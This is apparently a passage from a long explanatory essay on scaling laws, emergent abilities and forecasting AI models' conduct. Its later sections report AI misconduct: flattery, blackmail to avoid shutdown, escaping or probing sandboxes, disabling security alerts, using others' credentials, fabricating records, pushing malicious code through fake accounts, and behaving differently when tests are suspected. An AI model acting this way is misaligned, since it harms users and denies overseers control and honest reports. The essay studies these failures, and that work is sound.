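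*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with 115 points recovered from a figure. The range for a was more than forty times as wide as originally reported, but the best estimate was about 0.50, so the advice to scale size and data together still holds. The constants are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one team's data and architecture. The formula also leaves out the cost of running a finished model, which is lower for a smaller model. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 113 tokens per parameter.

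### No theory of the exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues had some theoretical grounds for their formula. For two-layer networks, theorists expect the size term to shrink as 1/√N, and a classical result on learning from random samples suggests that the data term can shrink no faster than 1/√D. The fitted exponents were well below ½. At the fitted exponent of 0.34, halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, compared with four times as many at an exponent of ½.

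Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture across realistic settings. Some theorists derive them from the number of directions in which the data vary. Others assume that a task consists of many small skills whose importance follows a power law. Still others assume that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units. The optimizer and architecture may also affect the exponents. Until a theory can reliably predict them, a team with a new architecture or kind of data has to train a series of models to find its curve.

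A formula that fits existing training runs well can still predict larger runs poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula describes the original training runs well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in computation grew. They propose a different model of the loss for such forecasts.

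### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI could not afford to tune a model of that size directly, so its engineers worked on making training behave the same way at every scale. They then fitted a simpler formula to smaller models trained in the same way:

L = aC^b + c

C is the computation, c is the floor, and the exponent b is negative. Each of the smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The engineers made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of its results, and it closely matched the final loss. They measured this loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data.

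OpenAI's engineers also forecast how well a model would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers found that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of computation. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1 percent, so that −ln(pass rate) is 4.6, and this number halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Over three such increases, the pass rate rises from 1 percent to 10, 32 and then 56 percent. This rise might surprise someone who plotted only the pass rate, even though −ln(pass rate) falls smoothly.

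The engineers based their predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and recorded them before GPT-4's training finished. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

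This is strong evidence that a developer with a stable training recipe can forecast a model's loss from models trained with far less computation. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because the forecast left out the problems that small models almost never solve, which are where a new ability would show. The report also gives no details of GPT-4's size, data or architecture, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

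Researchers can measure rare successes by allowing a model more attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed about 63 percent of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar law to the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. The exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.375 as the number of attempts increased. This means that a tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the curve above its floor by a factor of about 1.3 with few attempts and 2.4 with many. The number of attempts allowed therefore affects how predictable an ability looks.

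### Which abilities improve predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common predictable improvement is. They used published results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of many sizes on several collections of text, tested them on 46 tasks, and argued that performance follows a simple curve as pretraining loss changes. Lourie and colleagues plotted each task separately and sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves.

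| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a simple curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. The others included well-known tests that researchers use routinely.

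The pattern can also depend on how researchers measure it. To compare models trained on different text, they need to calculate the loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they calculated the loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they calculated it on program code.

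They then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

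Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the tests rather than the models, and the 39 percent figure could change with other models or better measurements. Lourie and colleagues accept this, and compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, before people learned how to train them reliably. But a developer forecasting a particular ability today can't assume that it will follow a simple curve.

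### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The breakthrough pattern has caused the most argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Nobody could have forecast the rise by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

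Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score often creates the jump. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors in different digits are independent, a steady improvement in each digit looks like this:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
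|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the apparent jumps became gradual increases.

This is a good argument against the idea that something must suddenly change inside the model. The jump still matters, because an account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless. In practice, a forecaster can follow the smooth measure and convert it into the score that matters, much as OpenAI did with the logarithm of the pass rate. But the forecaster has to know which smooth measure to follow before the ability appears. The method also doesn't always work, and Lourie and colleagues note that some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent" under other scores.

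Chance may explain some of these. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same architecture repeatedly with different random seeds. At some sizes, some runs learned the task, others failed, and few fell in between. Larger models were more likely to learn it.

If a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one scores 10 percent, small models average 18 percent when a tenth of them succeed, and larger models average 74 percent when four-fifths succeed. The average can rise smoothly with size even though every run scores either 10 or 90 percent. A developer who trains one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump between two neighbouring sizes, and a second developer using different random seeds could see it somewhere else. Giving partial credit won't remove this kind of jump, because the scoring method doesn't cause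 it. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so in such a case they could at most forecast the probability that it will have the ability.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

An engineer comparing two architectures may not need to forecast any ability. If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, the engineer would only need to find out which architecture reaches a given loss with less compute.

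Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that this is close to true as long as the training data stay the same. They compared more than 6,000 saved checkpoints from models with different architectures, sizes and optimizer settings. For each one they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on test questions, meaning how improbable the model found the correct answer. The two were related by

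test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the floors for the text and the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the architecture hardly moved the curve, and changing the model's size, the length of text it could process or the optimizer settings had almost no effect. Changing the training data moved it a lot.

The clearest comparison is between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention layers. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after training on 8 billion tokens.

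| Training data | Loss on similar text, both models | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Swapping one architecture for the other changed the test loss by at most 0.16, while swapping the data changed it by up to 0.87. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their data to suit the final tasks and their architecture for efficiency.

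Their result concerns the loss on correct answers, which isn't quite the same as ability. On one set of hard science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, although its loss followed the formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that accuracy on easy tasks followed the same trend with loss whether models applied normalization before or after each layer. But the transformer with separate sigmoids that Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy than its small rise in loss would suggest. Its loss wasn't equal to the baseline's, so this isn't strictly a counterexample, but it suggests that an unusual architecture can break the pattern.

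Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied conventional training and mostly small models. They mention that one method, adding layers gradually during training, does change how loss relates to accuracy. They also leave open whether models with the same losses behave alike in other ways.

### Same loss, different models

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they knew the rules that had generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost to that level. They then trained the models further on other tasks, or trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers.

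Models with nearly the same pretraining loss performed differently on these tasks. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and normally trained models did better than models the researchers had deliberately trained to transfer badly. The best models lay in flatter parts of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Liu and colleagues proved that the noise in SGD pushes training towards such regions.

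They also considered an extreme case, a look-up table that holds the exact probability of every missing word. This table has the lowest possible loss, but a simple classifier did worse using its probabilities than using the internal numbers of a trained network. The network had organised information about each sentence in a form the classifier could use.

The two studies can both be right, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what models predict without further training, while Liu and colleagues tested how useful models' internal representations are for a new task. Two models with identical predicted probabilities for every possible text will give the same answers when used as they are, but they can still respond differently to further training. Liu and colleagues also studied models close to the minimum loss, and wrote that getting this close was not yet feasible on real large-scale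 data. Chinchilla's loss was still about 0.25 above the minimum, by the original Chinchilla constants. Loss may become less useful for distinguishing between models as they get closer to the minimum.

Changing the data breaks the link for a simpler reason: the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose a validation set is 90 percent prose and 10 percent program code. One model has a loss of 2.00 on prose and 1.00 on code, and another has 1.95 on prose and 1.45 on code. Both average 1.90, but the first is much better at programming. Models trained on the same mixture seem to improve on all its parts together, so the average is a good guide to the loss on each part. A developer who adds more prose or removes some code changes how the losses on the parts relate to the average.

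*Small-Scale Experiments* therefore recommends using loss to compare architectures but not datasets. This is a serious limitation because the data affect the results more than the architecture does. The method also depends on finding well-tuned settings for the small models.

### Forecasts from the start of a training run

If the average loss hides useful information, a forecaster can use the loss on each word instead. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast language models' test scores. NeuNeu takes in the probabilities that a partly trained model gives to 256,000 words of ordinary text, along with that model's test scores so far, and predicts the model's later scores with a range of uncertainty. It doesn't assume that scores follow any particular curve.

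Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 datasets. Each run included scores on 66 tasks. They gave NeuNeu the first 20 percent of each new run and compared its forecasts with the scores from the rest of the run. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating each task's score to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true later losses.

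They tested whether the separate probabilities helped by comparing the full version with one that had no loss information and one that received only the average. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the full version was off by 0.5 points, the version without losses by 0.9, and the version with only the average by 1.8. The gain was much smaller on MMLU, where all three were off by 2.0 to 2.1 points.

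NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. The ranges that should have contained 80 percent of the later scores contained 77.6 percent. NeuNeu worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in its training data had 1 billion. It also worked on a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. It could forecast scores on tasks it had not seen in training, which the S-shaped curves cannot do because each curve applies to only one task.

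NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two models would finish ahead 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the S-shaped curves and 50 percent for guessing. Developers can use these predictions to stop weak runs early, though almost a quarter of them are wrong. The method needs a fifth of the run to be complete, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start. Hu and colleagues tested it on pretraining, and a forecast of test scores there does not cover the unexpected behaviour that fine-tuning can produce.

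## Predicting and steering a model's conduct

A model's conduct is what it tends to do when it could do several things. A chatbot that can find the flaw in a business plan might point it out or praise the plan anyway. A coding agent that cannot make a program pass its tests might admit this or delete the tests. Forecasts of loss and ability are little help in predicting which a model will do, since it can be equally capable of either.

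### How training shapes conduct

A model learns its range of possible conduct during pretraining. Web text comes from polite, rude, honest and dishonest writers, and a model must be able to continue all of it to predict it well. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, models seem to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this.

Fine-tuning on example answers then makes similar answers more likely, and reinforcement learning does the same for the model's own answers that receive a high reward.

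Knowing a network's architecture and learning rate does little to help predict how it will behave. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of the same network with identical settings, one on answers that agree with the user and one on answers that correct the user's mistakes. The copies will behave in opposite ways, because the examples determine the direction in which each training step moves the weights, while the learning rate affects how far.

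Even the fine-tuning examples are not enough to predict a model's conduct, because their effect depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on artificial documents about a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values.

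### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of fine-tuning with unexpected effects, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a Japanese summary of their paper in *Nature*, gives the main results. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that conflict with what its developers intend, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and on other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

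The model still answered those questions normally four-fifths of the time, so a quick check could easily miss the problem. If each answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being misaligned, someone who asks five questions has a 33 percent chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in others, but how the bad behaviour spreads remains unclear (Nature Asia, 2026).

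*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that a model trained to misbehave on one task can misbehave on others too. The paper introduces datasets that cause this effect more consistently, and offers a partial explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the task in its training data, but the general solution, misbehaving everywhere, is measurably more stable and efficient.

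A simplified model with two weights shows how a general solution can be the easier one to reach. Suppose a score determines how likely a bad answer is, and that one weight, u, affects every answer while another, v, affects only answers that contain code:

score on code = 3u + v

score on everything else = 3u

Both weights, u and v, start at zero, and the training data contain only bad code. The score on code is three times as sensitive to u as to v, so gradient descent moves u three times as far. When the score on code reaches 2, u is 0.6 and v is 0.2, and the score on everything else has risen to 1.8. There is a narrow solution, with u at 0 and v at 2, but it is more than three times as far from the starting point.

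In this model the learning rate changes how many steps training takes but not how much the bad behaviour spreads. The optimizer does affect the spread. Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, so both reach 0.5 and the score on everything else rises to 1.5 instead of 1.8. Changing the data has a much bigger effect. Adding enough ordinary questions with good answers holds u near zero, so the network has to learn the narrow solution. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell in advance which of them a new dataset will move or what else those weights affect.

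### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Whereas Betley and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-4o on bad examples, OpenAI caused an unwanted change in the same model while trying to improve it. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

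OpenAI published two explanations. The earlier, shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company designed the default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. A thread on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes its account of the cause. OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

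The programmer Willison (2025) had called the first explanation thin, but he welcomed the second for its detailed account of how OpenAI builds and tests updates. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and for this update the company added one based on the thumbs ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

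Adding a signal to the reward can reverse a model's conduct. Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus c times the predicted user rating, where the developer chooses the weight c.

| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Total if c = 0.4 | Total if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw in a plan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.4 |
| Praises the plan | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

Training favours the honest answer when the weight is below 0.6 and the flattering answer when it is higher. Both signals are reasonable on their own, since users often give low ratings for good reasons. A developer could calculate the threshold here because the table lists the rewards. In real training, the rewards vary across millions of conversations, and so does the weight at which training starts to favour flattery.

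To check the update, OpenAI relied on offline evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a poor way to detect it, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

OpenAI could have predicted the direction of the change if it had asked what rewarding approval would do, since a model rewarded for approval can be expected to seek it. Emergent misalignment was harder to foresee because nothing in the training data mentioned enslaving humanity.

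### Alignment training that generalizes, and training that doesn't

Developers also use fine-tuning to correct bad conduct, and they want the correction to generalise. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this problem to test which kinds of training improve conduct in situations the training didn't cover.

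They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, which include a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

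Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct a model's unethical behaviour by training it on dilemmas similar to those in the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not use such means. They then measured how often the trained model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in those tests.

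| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

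Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little on their own. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, for instance to be open and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the advice dataset, a user asks whether to break a norm or get around some form of supervision to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI, which faces no dilemma itself, gives a thoughtful reply.

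Training on either of the two best datasets gave equally good results on the test, but the advice dataset contained only 1/28 as much text and resembled the test much less. Training on it also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on held-out assessments of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in other situations.

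Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, also generalized. Training on these documents and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the training settings helped too. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools.

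The team found these methods much as other engineers find architectures. They tried many datasets, removed steps from the process that generated them, and measured the results. One ablation showed that the most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. The researchers have hypotheses about why their methods work but no complete explanation, and they tested mostly small and medium-sized models. They also warn that a score of 0 percent on their dilemmas does not rule out harmful conduct in situations they haven't thought of.

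*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of its models, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, which was the best of many attempts, but it complicates predicting conduct from training data. A dataset of insecure code changed a model's answers about philosophy, while a dataset of well-behaved AIs in dilemmas barely changed behaviour outside those dilemmas. Developers have no general theory from which they could have predicted which dataset would have the broader effect.

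### Estimating a change before fine-tuning

Reading a dataset's examples and removing the bad ones works less well than one would expect, though it is the most direct way to anticipate the dataset's effect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It had three odd traits that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotions, became confused about the date, and committed blackmail in the same kind of fictional dilemma that Anthropic had used.

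Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The remaining examples must therefore have passed the traits on too, although a filter found nothing wrong with them. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples or features caused this. Their results suggest that developers should check which model wrote the training data as well as what the data contain.

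Another approach uses the network's internal numbers to detect what someone reading its answers would miss. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. They averaged the outputs of the units in one layer for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the layer's outputs shift when the model is sycophantic.

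To estimate what a dataset will do, a developer runs its example answers through the model before any fine-tuning, along with the answers that the model itself would give to the same prompts:

predicted shift = average of v · h(example answer) − average of v · h(model's own answer)

Here h is the list of the layer's outputs for an answer, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the example answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1.2, the predicted shift is 1.8, and fine-tuning on the examples will probably make the model more sycophantic. A second dataset with a shift of 0.3 should have a weaker effect.

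Chen and colleagues found that such estimates correlated strongly with the traits that models showed after fine-tuning. They tested mainly sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This is evidence that developers can predict some changes in conduct without running the training. But a developer can use a correlation only to rank datasets, not to predict how often the finished model will flatter people. The developer also has to choose the trait first, so a method like this could have helped OpenAI before April 2025 only if someone there had decided to check the new training data for sycophancy.

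### What tests add

Because calculation can predict only some of a model's behaviour, developers rely on testing the finished model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three complementary methods. Fixed tests let developers compare models on known problems. Monitoring shows what models do in training and in real work, including things nobody thought to test. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and it turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. In the third method, AI agents act as auditors, repeatedly changing a task to look for conditions under which the model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

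The auditors are useful partly because ordinary tests can miss rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 1,800 tests, this is 1 in 600. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the tests would find no failure 98 percent of the time, yet a service that handles 10 million such tasks a day would produce about 100 failures in that time. An auditor can find such a case sooner by searching for it, but the auditor's success rate does not measure how often the failure occurs in normal use.

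These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use, but a few words of instructions can greatly change a model's conduct. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test that gives Claude routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and leaves something useful outside it. Recent models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of more than 1,700 scenarios, although they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less. Either figure could be the right forecast for a deployed model, depending on the instructions its deployers write.

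### When the model recognizes a test

Tests become harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise a scenario as artificial even if older models did not.

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all respected warnings less often in a test than in similar situations from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned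 being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

Success seems to have depended more on how a model interpreted the test's aim than on whether it recognized that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as part of an attack. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they would fail. Hsu and Arnesen could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

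Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

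| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic rated the risk of Mythos 5.2 behaving unsafely in high-stakes situations as low. But suspicion of being tested appeared in the model's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same tendency in a pre-release version. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation came up in 96 percent of cases in one test.

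An average can then hide a large difference between runs in which a model suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs and misbehaves in 1.5 percent of those, but misbehaves in 40 percent of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.96 × 1.5% + 0.04 × 40%, or about 3 percent. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of runs whether or not it suspects a test would have about the same overall rate. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is like the first model, but a low average alone cannot rule it out. Reporting separate rates for runs with and without suspicion would help, although the few runs without it might differ in other ways too.

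The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's report on the model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used readings of the model's internal numbers to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test. These readings linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because OpenAI's result shows that we cannot assume even the direction of the effect.

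During one of the UK institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real use if training caused it, but might not if awareness did.

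Monitoring models in real use could help settle such questions, but monitors usually rely on a model's actions and written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal numbers directly.

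## Does design by heuristics make behaviour unpredictable?

One argument for doubting that anyone can control a system built by trial and error has four steps:

1. Designers cannot derive a network's behaviour from its design.
2. Without a derivation, they have to predict behaviour from regularities they have observed.
3. Observed regularities may fail in new conditions.
4. So nobody can assure how the network will behave in new conditions.

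The first three steps are all partly true, but they support a weaker conclusion than the fourth.

### Testing the premises

Whether designers can derive behaviour depends on what counts as the design. The architecture and hyperparameters aren't enough, since two copies of a network behave differently after training on different examples. If the design also includes the training data and the random seed, it determines the result, at least in principle. Designers can then derive the behaviour by running the training, but they have a shorter method only for some properties. For example, the kernel formula gives the predictions of a very wide network trained lazily, and the clamp that DeepSeek's developers put on their expert layers keeps every hidden unit's output between −100 and 100, whatever the weights become.

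Better design rules would therefore not be enough to make behaviour predictable, since a developer with the ideal width, depth and learning rate could still reward flattery during training. And even someone who follows a textbook's suggestion to give a digit classifier 30 hidden units can calculate the trained network's output for any image. Designing by trial and error doesn't cause the surprises in behaviour; both happen largely because people cannot calculate what training will produce.

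The second step leaves out what can be calculated from the finished network. Suppose the sizes of the 784 weights of one hidden unit in the digit classifier add up to 50. If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, the unit's sum changes by at most 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so the unit's output changes by at most 0.125. This limit holds for every image, including kinds nobody has tested, and calculating it requires no theory of training.

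Such guarantees get looser when the calculation passes through many layers. A developer also has to state the property as a condition on numbers, which is easy for "the output changes by at most 0.125" and very hard for "the model does not flatter people". Simon and colleagues make the same point about pictures, where nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixel values. They remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express.

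The third step is true of every empirical science, including those with excellent theories. A bridge engineer relies on measurements of steel that might not hold for the next batch. If that possibility ruled out assurance, nobody could assure us that a bridge is safe. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that regularities in networks fail often, without warning, and by amounts nobody can bound. This is mostly false for the loss, as the GPT-4 forecast showed, but more plausible for behaviour, since experts did not foresee emergent misalignment.

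Developers can't tell from a network's architecture and training loss alone what it will predict on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes an example of this, called mode connectivity. When researchers train a network twice from different starting weights, they can find a simple path between the two sets of trained weights along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along this path have the same architecture and fit the training data about equally well, but they make different predictions on test examples.

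### Steam engines, medicines and bridges

People working without a theory have often made good predictions. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. Mine owners could still estimate how much coal an engine would burn and how much water it would pump, because each new engine burned similar fuel and did a similar job to the last.

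Safety was harder, because boilers sometimes burst. Engineers learned to fill a boiler with cold water and pump it to well above its working pressure. A boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch should hold at 100, so the test covers lower pressures without any theory of heat. The test is also fairly safe, because water hardly expands when it escapes through a crack. Boilers corrode, so inspectors have to test them again.

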